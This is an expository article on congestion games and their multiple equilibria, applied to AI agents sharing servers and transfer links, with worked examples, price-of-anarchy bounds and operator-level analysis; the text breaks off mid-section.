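# Multiple equilibria when AI agents share servers, tools and other limited capacity

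## Congestion games and why their stable outcomes can differ

A congestion game is a mathematical model of decision-makers who share limited resources, such as roads, network links or computers. Its defining feature is that how well a resource serves each user depends only on how many use it. Economists and computer scientists have studied these games since the 1970s, mostly as models of road traffic and computer networks.

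AI agents are a recent case. These are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools, and people often run several at once on the same machines. Suppose three agents each have one job that must run entirely on one of two servers, and each agent tries to minimize its own wait. The arrangement is stable, or what game theorists call an equilibrium, when no agent can shorten its wait by switching servers alone. There can be more than one equilibrium, and the total waiting time can differ between them. Theorists know a good deal about when this happens and how bad the worse equilibrium can be. The questions here are whether their results apply to fleets of AI agents and whether the worse equilibria matter there.

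AI agents already get in each other's way. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) ran eleven coding agents in parallel on one access key to a model provider. Three failed with connection errors, although the provider had enough capacity to serve all eleven in turn. The paper estimates that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures. *ToolSched* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) started 75 benchmark tasks together on a machine with 4 GB of memory, and 11 of them failed. With a scheduler that staggered the commands, all 75 finished, in slightly less time. The paper notes that an agent working inside its own container does not by default know that the others exist. In a simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), five agents request computing power from one server, and a throttling rule cuts every agent's share when their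 total requests are too high. In all three cases, agents crowd a single resource, and the remedy is to ask for less or to wait. When agents can choose between servers, a further difficulty is which of several stable arrangements they end up in.

### Three tasks on two servers

Call the servers A and B, and call each job a task. A task on server A takes as many minutes as there are tasks on A: one minute if it is alone, then two, then three. Server B is two minutes slower at every load, so a task there takes three minutes if it is alone, then four, then five. Each task belongs to a different agent. (In the theory an agent is simply whoever decides where a task goes, and need not be a program at all.)

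In the general definition, which Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games*, set out, a congestion game consists of players, resources, a list of permitted choices for each player, and for each resource a delay that depends only on the number of its users. A full record of which agent uses which server is an assignment. The number of tasks on each server, whoever sent them, is the load pattern. Total cost is the sum of the delays of all tasks. Three tasks on two servers allow four load patterns:

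| Tasks on A and B | Delay on A | Delay on B | Total cost | Potential | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 3 | – | 9 | 6 | yes |
| 2 and 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 | yes |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 8 | no |
| 0 and 3 | – | 5 | 15 | 12 | no |

With all three tasks on A, each takes three minutes. An agent that moved to B would be alone there but still wait three minutes, so it has no reason to move. This assignment is a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning that no single agent can lower its own cost by changing only its own choice. Having two tasks on A and one on B is also an equilibrium, because the agent on B waits three minutes and would wait just as long on A, while the agents on A wait two minutes and would wait four on B. In every other assignment, an agent on B would wait less by moving to A.

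The lowest possible total is 7 minutes. The price of anarchy is the total at the worst equilibrium divided by that minimum, here 9/7, or about 1.29. The price of stability uses the total at the best equilibrium instead, which gives 1. Researchers usually quote the price of anarchy as an upper bound for a class of games. When delays rise linearly with load, that bound is 5/2 for equal-sized tasks that can't be split and 4/3 for traffic that can be divided into arbitrarily small amounts, according to *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* (2020).

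### Why an equilibrium always exists

Agents who keep reacting to one another might conceivably go round in circles for ever. For games in general, the mathematician John Nash's theorem guarantees only a mixed equilibrium, in which agents choose at random with fixed probabilities. Rosenthal (1973), in *The network equilibrium problem in integers*, proved something stronger for equal tasks, by means of a function that game theorists now call the potential (the fifth column above). Imagine the tasks on each server arriving one after another, each paying the delay that holds at the moment it arrives, and add up the payments. With a tasks on A and b tasks on B, and with dA and dB for the delays, the potential is

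Φ = [dA(1) + dA(2) + … + dA(a)] + [dB(1) + dB(2) + … + dB(b)].

Suppose one agent moves from A to B. The first bracket loses its last term, dA(a), which was the agent's delay before the move. The second gains dB(b + 1), which is its delay after the move. The potential therefore changes by the same amount as the agent's delay, so every move that shortens an agent's own delay also lowers the potential. Because there are only finitely many assignments (eight here), such moves must eventually end at an assignment where no agent can shorten its delay by moving alone. The same argument holds for routes made of several links, where we add up the delays on the links the agent leaves and on those it joins. Delays need not rise with load, but the tasks must be equal, because with unequal tasks the sum generally depends on the order of arrival.

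Waste arises because selfish agents minimise the potential rather than the total delay. The third task on A adds only its own delay, three minutes, to the potential. It adds five minutes to the total delay, because it also slows each of the two tasks already there by a minute. So the two equilibria have the same potential, 6, but total delays of 9 and 7 minutes.

### Whole tasks on a convex potential

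If the same three units of work could be split in any proportion, the sums in the potential would become areas under the delay curves, a²/2 + 2b + b²/2 with a + b = 3. Plotted against the load on A, this function is convex, or bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point at 2.5 units on A and half a unit on B. From any other split, shifting a little work toward that point lowers the potential, so only the lowest point can be an equilibrium.

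Because tasks can't be split, the load can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Loads 2 and 3 are equally close to the minimum of the potential, on either side of it. They have the same potential, and no neighboring load has a lower one. More generally, Altman and Touati (2015) explain in *Load Balancing Congestion Games and their Asymptotic Behavior* that the potential may be convex, but the set of assignments is not, so several assignments can be local minima.

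Bilò and colleagues prove that when identical agents each pick one server from the same list, and delays never fall with load, all equilibria have the same potential. Several load patterns can then be stable only through exact ties, as with the agent who waits three minutes on either server. If server B's delay were a tenth of a minute shorter, the tie would break and the equilibrium with everyone on A would vanish. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, find that in any game that attains the worst possible price of anarchy for its class, every agent is likewise indifferent between its equilibrium choice and its choice in the best assignment. But a bad equilibrium well short of that worst case can be stable without ties. If server B's delay were a tenth of a minute longer instead, the better equilibrium would vanish,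 and all three agents would strictly prefer A, for a total of 9 minutes where 7.1 was possible.

Once choices interact in more than one dimension, multiplicity no longer needs ties. Ui (2006), in *Discrete Concavity for Potential Games*, gives a small example with two players who each pick a number between 0 and 1. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, the potential is

x² + y² − xy − x/3 − y/2.

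This function is bowl-shaped, with its only minimum at x = 7/18 and y = 4/9. If the players may choose only 0 or 1, four points remain. The function's value is 0 at (0, 0), 1/6 at (1, 1), and 1/2 and 2/3 at the other two. Either player who moves alone from (1, 1) raises the value, so both stay, although moving together to (0, 0) would lower it. Ui also states a condition that excludes such traps. Between any two points two steps apart, there must be an intermediate point that is better than the worse of the two, or at least as good as both if they are equal. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) fail this condition. Networks can produce the same trap, and a pair of servers with a transfer link between them is enough. Rosenthal drew a network with two travellers and two equilibria, only one of which minimises the potential.

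Indivisible units can also shift an equilibrium without creating additional ones. In another of Rosenthal's networks, six travellers each choose between a private road, which costs 40 times the square of its flow, and a common road, which costs seven plus its flow. If travellers could be divided, each would send half of itself down each road, both roads would cost 10, and the common road would carry 3 units. Because they can't be divided, all six take the common road, which then costs each of them 13, compared with 40 for a private road. Rounding a solution that treats tasks as divisible can therefore misstate a load by a factor of two, even when there is only one equilibrium.

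### Who decides

The number of equilibria depends on who controls how much of the work. Altman and Touati distinguish four cases, and the two servers above can illustrate all four with the same three units of work.

| Decision-makers | Load on A and B at equilibrium | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitesimal traffic | 2.5 and 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Three operators, each with one divisible unit | 2.25 and 0.75 | 7.125 |
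| Three agents, each with one whole task | 3 and 0, or 2 and 1 | 9 or 7 |
| Two operators, one with two whole tasks and one with a single task | 2 and 1 | 7 |

Traffic is infinitesimal when it consists of so many small users that no single user affects the delay. Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues recall in *Equilibria of Atomic Flow Games are not Unique* that, under weak assumptions, all equilibria of infinitesimal traffic produce the same delays.

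An operator is a single decision-maker who places a quantity of work and cares about its total or average delay. Bhaskar and colleagues describe one as a coalition of small users. Operators with divisible traffic consider how each part of their work delays the rest, which is why they do slightly better in the table than infinitesimal users. On plain parallel servers they have exactly one equilibrium if delays are smooth, strictly increasing and convex. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026) extends this result to a much wider family of choices. On general networks, Bhaskar and colleagues showed that uniqueness can fail, and the curvature of the delays then matters. *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026) locates the boundary. For n operators, load times the second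 derivative of the delay must not exceed 2(n + 1)/(n − 1) times the first derivative. Delays that grow as a power of the load pass this test up to the seventh power for two operators, the fifth for three, and the third for any number. Servers close to saturation, the load near which one more task raises delay steeply, fail it.

One agent per task is Rosenthal's case, with an equilibrium always and often several.

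Rosenthal's proof that an equilibrium exists does not cover operators with many indivisible tasks, and he gave an example that has none. One driver and a dispatcher with two vehicles choose between a left and a right road. If the driver goes left, the dispatcher does best to split the vehicles. The driver then prefers the right road, where the delay is 6 instead of 7. The dispatcher responds by sending both vehicles right, for a total delay of 14 instead of 15. The driver then returns to the left road, for a delay of 5 instead of 7, so no assignment is stable. Harks notes that an equilibrium always exists on parallel servers whose delays rise linearly. There may be several, but their loads differ from those of the equilibrium for divisible tasks by at most a constant times nm²k, for n operators, m servers and tasks of size k.

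Task size matters for single agents as well. If each of the three tasks is split in half and every half has its own agent, only one load pattern is stable, with five halves on A and one on B. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020) shows more generally that, under suitable conditions, the price of anarchy and the price of stability both approach the value for infinitesimal traffic as a game grows large. Harmful differences between equilibria are therefore mainly a concern for fleets with few tasks per server, or with tasks large enough to change a server's delay on their own.

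### Different assignments, different loads

Four of the eight ways to assign three tasks to A and B are equilibria. One puts all three tasks on A. The other three put two tasks on A and one on B, and differ only in whose task is on B. In *Uniqueness of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games*, Harks and Timmermans (2018) make the same distinction for divisible traffic, between equilibria that differ in who uses which resource and equilibria that differ in the total load on some resource. Swapping whose task is on B affects only fairness, because it changes who waits three minutes but not the total delay. Changing the loads can slow the whole fleet. Someone forecasting a system's delays may therefore need only the loads to be unique. For instance, *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that the equilibrium level of congestion is unique in a model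 of users sharing a language-model service, without trying to prove that each user's behavior is unique.

The two operators in the last row of the table have two equilibria of the harmless kind. In the first, the larger operator puts one task on each server and spends 5 minutes, while the smaller spends 2. In the second, the larger puts both tasks on A and spends 4 minutes, while the smaller spends 3 on B. The total is 7 minutes either way, so the difference doesn't matter to those who run the fleet as a whole, but the larger operator prefers the second equilibrium and the smaller prefers the first.

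A game is symmetric when all its decision-makers face the same options and consequences, as the three agents do. The agents can still act differently in equilibrium, as when two use A and one uses B, and this is almost unavoidable when tasks can't be split. Operators can behave alike even when their individual tasks do not. Suppose two operators have two tasks each and share two identical servers, where a task takes as many minutes as there are tasks on its server. In one equilibrium, each operator puts one task on each server, so the operators behave alike. In another, one operator puts both tasks on the first server and the other puts both on the second, so the operators behave differently. Every task takes two minutes in both cases. Altman and Touati use "symmetric" to compare the two sources of tasks, so an equilibrium can be symmetric in their sense even if tasks from the same source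 take different routes and wait for different times.

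## Two servers with a transfer link, where each task chooses for itself

When identical agents choose among parallel servers, more than one load pattern can be stable only if there are exact ties. A link between two servers removes that restriction. Altman and Touati study a system in which N tasks arrive at server A and another N at server B. Each task has its own agent, which tries to minimize only that task's delay and either keeps the task where it arrived or sends it across a transfer link to the other server. The servers are equally fast and receive equally many tasks, so moving tasks between them doesn't benefit the system as a whole. Yet the agents can settle into a stable arrangement in which some or even all of the tasks cross.

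All delays are linear in the number of tasks. The link takes a/N minutes for every task on it, counting both directions together, and a server takes b/N minutes for every task it processes. A task that crosses waits for the link and then for the server at the other end. A server with N tasks always takes b minutes, so a larger N makes each task smaller without adding work.

### When detours are stable

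A detour is a task that crosses the link. If p tasks cross from A to B and q cross from B to A, then A processes N − p + q tasks, B processes N + p − q, and the link carries p + q.

At every equilibrium, the two servers send each other equal numbers of tasks, so p = q. Suppose p were larger than q. Server B would then have at least two more tasks than A. An agent whose task had crossed from A to B could bring it home, and A would still have fewer tasks than B had before the move. The task would wait less at the server and avoid the link, so the agent would move it, and the original arrangement was not an equilibrium. The same argument with the servers exchanged rules out q larger than p.

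Now let k tasks cross from each side. Both servers process N tasks, exactly as if nobody had crossed, and the link carries 2k. A task that stayed at home waits b minutes. It has no reason to cross, since it would be the (N + 1)th task at the other server and would have to wait for the link as well. A detour waits b + 2ak/N minutes. If it went home it would avoid the link, but it would be the (N + 1)th task there and wait b + b/N minutes. So its agent leaves it where it is as long as

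2ak/N ≤ b/N, or k ≤ b/(2a).

k also can't exceed N, so every whole number k from 0 to the smaller of N and b/(2a) gives a stable load pattern. Tasks keep detouring because a task from the other side has taken each one's place at its home server, and waiting for the link delays a task less than joining its home server as an additional task would.

### Six load patterns for ten tasks

If a = 1, b = 10 and N = 5, the link takes 0.2 minutes per task and a server takes 2 minutes. Since b/(2a) is 5, any number of detours from 0 to 5 per side is stable.

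| Detours from each side | Delay of a task at home | Delay of a detour | Its delay if it went home alone | Total cost | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | – | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 10 | 10.4 | 12 | 100.8 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 10 | 10.8 | 12 | 103.2 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 10 | 11.2 | 12 | 107.2 | 7.2% |
| 4 | 10 | 11.6 | 12 | 112.8 | 12.8% |
| 5 | – | 12 | 12 | 120 | 20% |

These six load patterns cover 252 of the 1,024 possible assignments, because most patterns can arise with different tasks crossing. Only one assignment has no task crossing and only one has every task crossing, but 100 have two tasks crossing from each side.

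In every equilibrium, tasks that stay at home wait 10 minutes, and only those that cross wait longer. When four tasks cross from each side, those eight wait 11.6 minutes and the other two wait 10, although all ten had the same options. When all ten cross, each waits 12 minutes, longer than it would without the link. Kameda, Altman and colleagues found the same kind of paradox in *Braess-like paradoxes in distributed computer systems* (2000), where adding capacity can slow every user of a distributed system. In their model, this happens only with a finite number of users.

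The equilibrium with five detours from each side depends on a tie, because a detoured task would wait the same 12 minutes at home. A slightly slower link would eliminate it and leave four detours from each side as the worst case, at about 13% above the minimum. In the equilibria with one to four detours from each side, each detoured task would wait strictly longer at home, so small changes in the delays don't disturb them. The potential of the six load patterns rises from 60 with no detours to 60.6, 62, 64.2, 67.2 and 71, and each value is a local minimum. To get from one detour per side to none by single moves, the agents would have to pass through an assignment with a potential of 62.2, so one of them would have to accept a longer delay.

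The trap also exists when the best assignment uses the link. Suppose seven tasks arrive at A and three at B, with the same delays as before. If no task crosses, the total is 116 minutes. Sending two tasks from A to B reduces it to 100.8, the lowest possible total, and this assignment is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for three tasks to cross from A and one from B, or four and two, or five and three. The last of these takes 112.8 minutes in total, which is 12% more than the best assignment but still less than the 116 minutes without a link.

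### Moving back in pairs

In the earlier example with five tasks per server and three detours from each side, each detoured task waits 11.2 minutes and would wait 12 if it alone returned to its home server. If one detoured task from A and one from B return at the same time, each takes the place the other left, so both servers still have five tasks and the two returning tasks now wait 10 minutes. The four remaining detoured tasks each wait 0.4 minutes less because the link is less busy. No task waits longer, and two more such swaps return every task to its home server.

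Two agents can therefore escape an equilibrium that neither could escape alone. The swap needs one task from each side, so even an operator that placed all of A's tasks could not carry it out alone. Either the two agents must know of each other, or a scheduler must move both tasks.

An arrangement that withstands such joint moves is called a strong Nash equilibrium, a concept that *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) credits to Aumann. In such an equilibrium, no group of agents can change its choices together in a way that benefits every member. Having no detours meets this condition. If a group sends equal numbers of tasks across in both directions, the link makes them all worse off and they gain nothing at the servers. If it sends more tasks from one side, the tasks from that side arrive at the busier server. None of the other five load patterns meets the condition,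 because in each of them two agents can both gain by changing their choices together.

The detours would persist even if each agent tried to minimize the total delay of all ten tasks instead of its own. When all ten tasks cross the link, the total is 120 minutes. If one returned to its home server, the link would carry nine tasks and the servers would have six and four, for a total of 120.2 minutes. Each agent would therefore leave its task where it was. All six load patterns are stable for such agents too.

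Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making*, examine this effect in congestion games generally. They recall that with linear delays the price of anarchy is 3 when each agent minimizes the total cost, compared with 5/2 when each minimizes its own. They conclude that much of the waste arises because agents decide one at a time. They then let any group up to a given size choose jointly to reduce the total cost, and compute bounds on the worst remaining equilibrium. The bounds improve as the permitted group size grows. In the network with a transfer link, groups of two are enough to guarantee the best outcome.

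### Order of arrival

We can list the equilibria without knowing which one the agents will reach. In one simple case, tasks arrive one at a time, and each takes the route that is best for it at that moment and never switches.

Suppose all five of server A's tasks arrive before any of B's. The first finds both servers empty and stays at A. The second would wait 4 minutes at A but only 2.2 at B, including the link, so it crosses. The third stays, the fourth crosses and the fifth stays. Server A now has three tasks and B has two. Then B's tasks arrive. The first two stay. The third would wait 10 minutes at B, which now has four tasks, but only 8.6 at A, so it crosses. The fourth stays and the fifth crosses. The result has two detours from each side and is 3.2% above the minimum.

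Each agent chose the best route available at the time. The early detours made sense while server B was idle, and B's tasks later went to A because tasks from A had taken up room at B. If tasks had arrived alternately at A and B, none would have crossed. The outcome also depends on the order in which agents react. Suppose three tasks have crossed from A and two from B, so that B is the busier server. If an agent whose task crossed from A reacts first, it moves the task back to A and the system settles at two detours per side. If an agent whose task stayed at B reacts first, it sends the task to A and the system settles at three detours per side.

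With five tasks per server, the single pass happens to end at an equilibrium, but with 20 tasks per server and the same a and b, it doesn't. If ties go to the server where the task arrived, nine tasks cross from A and eight from B. The total is then 3.9% above the minimum, whereas the worst equilibrium is only 1.25% above it. Agents that can't revise their choices may therefore do worse than they would at any equilibrium. Bilò and Vinci (2022), in *The Impact of Selfish Behavior in Load Balancing Games*, show that when agents with equal tasks and linear delays choose once, in an unfavorable order, the total can reach 2 + √5, or about 4.24, times the minimum, even if every task uses only one server.

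Those agents look only at the present state, but an agent that foresees how later agents will respond can sometimes do better. With one task per server, an agent that moves first and keeps its task at home can count on the other to do the same, so the bad equilibrium disappears. *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* (van den Bosse, Uetz and Walter, 2022) reports that for two agents with equal tasks and linear delays, foresight lowers the worst case from 2 to 1.5. With three agents, foresight lowers it from 2.5 to about 2.13. With four, the worst case with foresight is about 2.65, which is higher than without it.

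### Whether the cost is unbounded

With k detours from each side, the total cost is 2bN + 4ak²/N. The minimum is 2bN, so the ratio is

1 + 2ak²/(bN²).

Altman and Touati set k to b/(2a), the largest value their stability condition allows, and obtain a price of anarchy of 1 + b/(2aN²). Because b/a can be arbitrarily large, they conclude that the price of anarchy is unbounded. They overlook that only N tasks arrive at each server, so k cannot exceed N. For N = 5, a = 1 and b = 1,000, they assume 500 detours from each side and get a ratio of 21. With five detours from each side, the most possible, the ratio is 1.002.

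A recomputation with the limit in place gives a much milder result. The excess can be written as a product of three factors:

2ak²/(bN²) = (2ak/b) × (k/N) × (1/N).

The factor 2ak/b is at most 1, since otherwise the detours would not be stable, and k/N is at most 1 because no more than N tasks can cross. So with linear delays the price of anarchy of this network is at most 1 + 1/N. It reaches that value when b = 2aN, as in the example with five tasks per server. The 20% excess in that example is therefore the largest possible for N = 5. The largest excess for any N is 100%, which occurs with a single task per server.

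Making the servers slower has two opposite effects on the ratio. A task that has crossed the link gains less by returning to its own server, because one more task there adds more delay. But the time wasted on the link becomes a smaller part of the total delay. Once all the tasks have crossed, only the second effect is left, so the ratio falls. The price of stability remains 1, since having no detours is always an equilibrium.

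### Servers close to saturation

Linear delays are a mild assumption. A real server can run smoothly up to some load and then slow down sharply, and the stability condition extends easily to that case. Let b(x) be the delay at a server that processes x times N tasks, and let a(x) be the delay on the link when it carries x times N tasks. If a fraction x of the tasks crosses from each side, a detour waits a(2x) + b(1) minutes. At home it would wait b(1 + 1/N). The arrangement is stable if

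a(2x) ≤ b(1 + 1/N) − b(1).

If equal loads are best for the system, the total delay is 1 + x·a(2x)/b(1) times the minimum. Since x is at most 1 and the stability condition limits a(2x), the price of anarchy is at most b(1 + 1/N)/b(1), the factor by which one additional task lengthens the delay at a normally loaded server. For linear delays that factor is 1 + 1/N, as before.

The factor can be large for a server near its limit. Suppose b(x) = 1/(1.25 − x), the typical shape of the average delay in a simple queue. The delay goes to infinity as the load approaches 1.25 times its normal level. Let the link's delay be a(x) = 8x, and let N be 5 again. A server takes 1/0.25 = 4 minutes at its normal load of five tasks, and 1/0.05 = 20 minutes with a sixth. A seventh would exceed its capacity.

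A task that crosses will therefore accept up to 16 minutes on the link to avoid being the sixth task on its home server. When k tasks cross from each side, the link takes 3.2k minutes, so any k from 0 to 5 is stable. If no tasks cross, each of the ten waits 4 minutes, for a total of 40 minutes. If all of them cross, each waits 20 minutes, for a total of 200 minutes, so the worst equilibrium has five times the total waiting time of the best.

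As in the linear example, the equilibrium where every task crosses depends on a tie, but the one with four detours from each side does not. In that equilibrium, eight tasks wait 16.8 minutes each and two wait 4 minutes each. The total wait is 142.4 minutes, or 3.56 times the minimum.

The danger disappears quickly as servers gain spare capacity. If the delay went to infinity at 1.5 times the normal load instead of 1.25, a server would take 2 minutes with five tasks and 3.3 with six. Even with only one detour from each side, each detouring task would spend 3.2 minutes on the link to save 1.3, so both would return to their own servers, and the only equilibrium would have no detours. With less spare capacity, the danger grows. At a limit of 1.21, a sixth task multiplies the delay by 21, and with a suitably slow link, tasks take 21 times as long in the worst equilibrium as in the best. Altman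 and Touati's claim of an unbounded price of anarchy therefore fails for the linear delays they assumed but holds for delays of this kind.

The general theory shows the same dependence on the shape of the delays. For delays that are polynomials of degree d, Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein prove in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow* that the price of anarchy is finite but grows roughly as d raised to a multiple of d. *The Price of Anarchy is Unbounded for Congestion Games* (2013) covers delays that grow faster than any polynomial, where the price of anarchy has no bound. How steeply delays rise on servers that run language models has to be measured.

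### Many small tasks

Both examples had only five tasks per server. The table shows the worst equilibrium as N grows while the delay curves and total work stay the same, so each task becomes smaller.

| Tasks per server | Linear delays: stable load patterns | Linear delays: worst cost relative to best | Queue-like delays: stable load patterns | Queue-like delays: worst cost relative to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
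| 5 | 6 | 1.20 | 6 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.14 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 6 | 1.08 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 6 | 1.05 | 2 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 6 | 1.01 | 2 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 6 | 1.0005 | 2 | 1.0004 |

With linear delays, the number of stable load patterns never falls as the number of tasks N grows, because b/(2a) doesn't depend on N. But the extra equilibria become harmless, since five detours are a much smaller share of a hundred tasks than of five. With queue-like delays, the worst ratio drops from 5 to 2 when N rises from five to six, because each task is smaller and adding one to a server leaves it further from its limit.

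In the limit of infinitesimal traffic, only the equilibrium without detours remains. A task that runs on its home server then adds no noticeable delay there, so it has no reason to spend time on the link. Jacquot and Wan (2018), in *Routing Game on Parallel Networks*, recount a more general result by Milchtaich for agents who each pick one resource. If many small copies replace each agent and the total load stays the same, the equilibria generically converge to the single equilibrium of infinitesimal traffic. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* covers routes with several links, tasks of different sizes, and mixed equilibria. Even two identical parallel links have many mixed equilibria, in which some agents always use one link, some always use the other, and the rest choose at random. As the tasks shrink, the loads in all these equilibria approach an even split.

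These results hold the delay curves fixed while the tasks shrink, so they don't guarantee that a large fleet is safe. For the queue-like delay, the risk depends on H, the number of additional tasks a server could take before its delay became infinite. One more task multiplies the delay by H/(H − 1). In the example, a server with five tasks had room for 1.25 more, which gives a factor of 5. A server with 100 tasks and room for 1.25 more has the same factor, and with a slow enough link, the delay in the worst equilibrium is again five times that in the best. The problem can therefore persist at any scale if the operator keeps adding tasks until the servers are nearly full. With room for 20 more tasks, the factor is only 1.05.

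Agents can also be small contributors if their tasks are full-size but only occasionally present. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* analyses this case too, with a growing number of agents who each take part with a shrinking probability. The loads then approach Poisson distributions, which describe the number of rare independent events in a given period, rather than fixed values. The average loads are those of an equilibrium for infinitesimal traffic with suitably adjusted delays. As the number of agents grows, the choice among equilibria matters less, but random surges remain and would still cause problems for a server near saturation.

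### How the network compares with the worst cases

With one task per server and b = 2a, the network with a transfer link has a price of anarchy of 2. Both tasks cross the link, and each waits twice as long as it would if both stayed on their own servers. According to van den Bosse and colleagues, 2 is the worst possible value for any congestion game with two agents, equal tasks and linear delays. For three or more agents, the worst value is 5/2. With five tasks per server (ten agents), the network reaches only 1.2.

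The proof of the general bound shows where the difference comes from. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis (2008), in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, give a short version, which is easiest to follow when each resource's delay equals its number of users. Let n be the number of users of a resource at equilibrium, and m the number in the best assignment. The total cost at equilibrium is the sum of n² over all resources, because n users each wait n minutes. Every agent waits no longer than it would if it switched to its route in the best assignment, where it would find at most n + 1 users on each resource, including itself. Adding up these conditions for all agents gives

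sum of n² ≤ sum of m(n + 1).

For whole numbers m and n, m(n + 1) is at most n²/3 + 5m²/3. Substituting this and collecting the terms in n² shows that two thirds of the equilibrium cost is at most five thirds of the minimum cost, so the equilibrium cost is at most 5/2 times the minimum.

The ratio reaches 5/2 only if the inequality for whole numbers holds with equality on every resource. That happens when one agent uses the resource in the best assignment and one or two use it at equilibrium. Awerbuch and colleagues construct such a network with three nodes, U, V and W, and four agents. Two agents start at U, one going to V and the other to W. Of the other two, one goes from V to W and one from W to V. In the best assignment, each agent takes its direct link and waits one minute, for a total of 4. At the bad equilibrium, each agent goes through the third node instead. The two agents that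 start at U wait 3 minutes each and the others wait 2, for a total of 10. No agent gains by switching to its direct link, because other agents' detours now use it.

The detours in Altman and Touati's network do less damage. Each server has N tasks at every equilibrium, as in the best assignment, so all the waste is on the transfer link. An agent that returns to its own server joins N other tasks there, which is only a weak deterrent when N is large and the delay is linear. In the three-node network, by contrast, an agent that starts from U would return to a direct link that already carries two others, raising its load to three.

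The price of stability can also exceed 1 in other networks. With linear delays, its worst value is 1 + √3/3, or about 1.58. The known example is much more elaborate than two servers and a link. Christodoulou and colleagues describe a game in which n agents have two options each and a further group of agents must all use one common resource. The game has n² other resources, most of which appear in the options of two different agents. At equilibrium, all n agents join the common resource and slow down the group that can't leave it. The ratio approaches 1.58 only as n goes to infinity.

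Bilò and Vinci note that the price of anarchy can reach 5/2 even without overlapping routes, when every task uses a single server but different tasks have access to different servers. If the servers are also identical, it falls to about 2.01. If every task can use every server and the servers may differ, it is 4/3. If the servers are identical and open to every task, every equilibrium spreads equal tasks as evenly as possible, so no equilibrium is worse than the optimum. Restrictions on where a task may run, such as a requirement for a particular model or tool, can therefore make bad equilibria considerably worse, even in a system without transfer links.

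## Two operators that each place many tasks

Suppose two operators, instead of one agent per task, control the tasks on the network with a transfer link. One operator owns all N tasks that arrive at server A, and the other owns all N that arrive at B. Each runs a scheduler that decides which of its own tasks cross the link, and each wants the lowest average delay across all its tasks. Altman and Touati also analyse this case.

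Operators don't always waste less than individual agents, even though each operator takes into account how its own tasks slow one another down. In the earlier example with five tasks per server (a = 1, b = 10), individual agents could settle at any number of detours from 0 to 5 per side, with a cost between 0% and 20% above the minimum. Two operators settle at two or three detours per side, 3.2% or 7.2% above the minimum, so they avoid the worst equilibria but also miss the best one, which has no detours.

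### What an operator gains from a detour

If no task crosses, every task waits b minutes. Now the operator at A sends one task to B. That task waits a/N minutes on the link and b/N minutes longer at the server, because it is the (N + 1)th task there. But each of the N − 1 tasks left at A waits b/N minutes less. The operator gains if

(N − 1)b > a + b, or N > a/b + 2.

The other operator's N tasks each wait b/N minutes longer, b minutes in all, and the operator at A ignores this.

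An agent with a single task would never make this move, because the relief goes to other agents' tasks, but an operator with enough tasks would. As N grows with the total work unchanged, the extra delay of the first diverted task shrinks towards zero, while the total time saved by the tasks left behind approaches b minutes. Having no detours is therefore an equilibrium for operators only if N is at most a/b + 2, which is seven tasks each if a = 10 and b = 2, but only two if a = 1 and b = 3.

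In general, let the operator at A divert p tasks and the operator at B divert q. The N − p tasks that stay at A each wait b(N − p + q)/N minutes. The p diverted tasks each wait a(p + q)/N minutes on the link and b(N + p − q)/N minutes at B. The average over all N tasks is

U = b − bp/N + bq/N + (a + 2b)(p/N)² + (a − 2b)(p/N)(q/N).

The other operator's cost is the same expression with p and q exchanged. For a given q, U is a quadratic function of p with its minimum at

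p* = [bN + (2b − a)q] / [2(a + 2b)].

The curve is symmetric around its minimum, so an operator that can place only whole tasks does best at the whole number nearest to p*. If p* is halfway between two whole numbers, both are equally good.

Rounding creates the extra equilibria. Without it, each operator's best response is a straight line when plotted against the other's choice, and the two lines cross once, where both divert bN/(3a + 2b) tasks. Rounding turns each line into a staircase, and the two staircases can meet at several points.

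The potential gives another view of the same thing. When one operator changes its choice, its average delay times N² changes by exactly as much as

−bN(p + q) + (a + 2b)(p² + q²) + (a − 2b)pq.

As with individual agents, this function is bowl-shaped but can have several stable whole-number points. Operators that take turns improving their own costs always reach one. On other networks, operators that must place whole tasks may have no equilibrium, as Rosenthal's example showed. *Resource Competition on Integral Polymatroids* (2014) cites a proof by Dunkel and Schulz that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

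The sign of a − 2b determines how each operator reacts to the other. When B's operator diverts one more task, server A gains a task and server B loses one. This makes server B more attractive to A's operator by 2b/N minutes per task, but it also slows the link by a/N minutes.

### A fast link: both operators do the same

If a is less than 2b, the effect on the servers outweighs the effect on the link, and each operator wants to divert more tasks when the other does. Altman and Touati prove that both then divert the same number at every equilibrium. Suppose they divert different numbers, p and q. If each operator in turn switched to the other's number while the other stayed put, the two changes in average delay would add up to −(2b − a)(p − q)²/N². This sum is negative, so at least one operator would reduce its average delay by switching, and the original arrangement was not an equilibrium.

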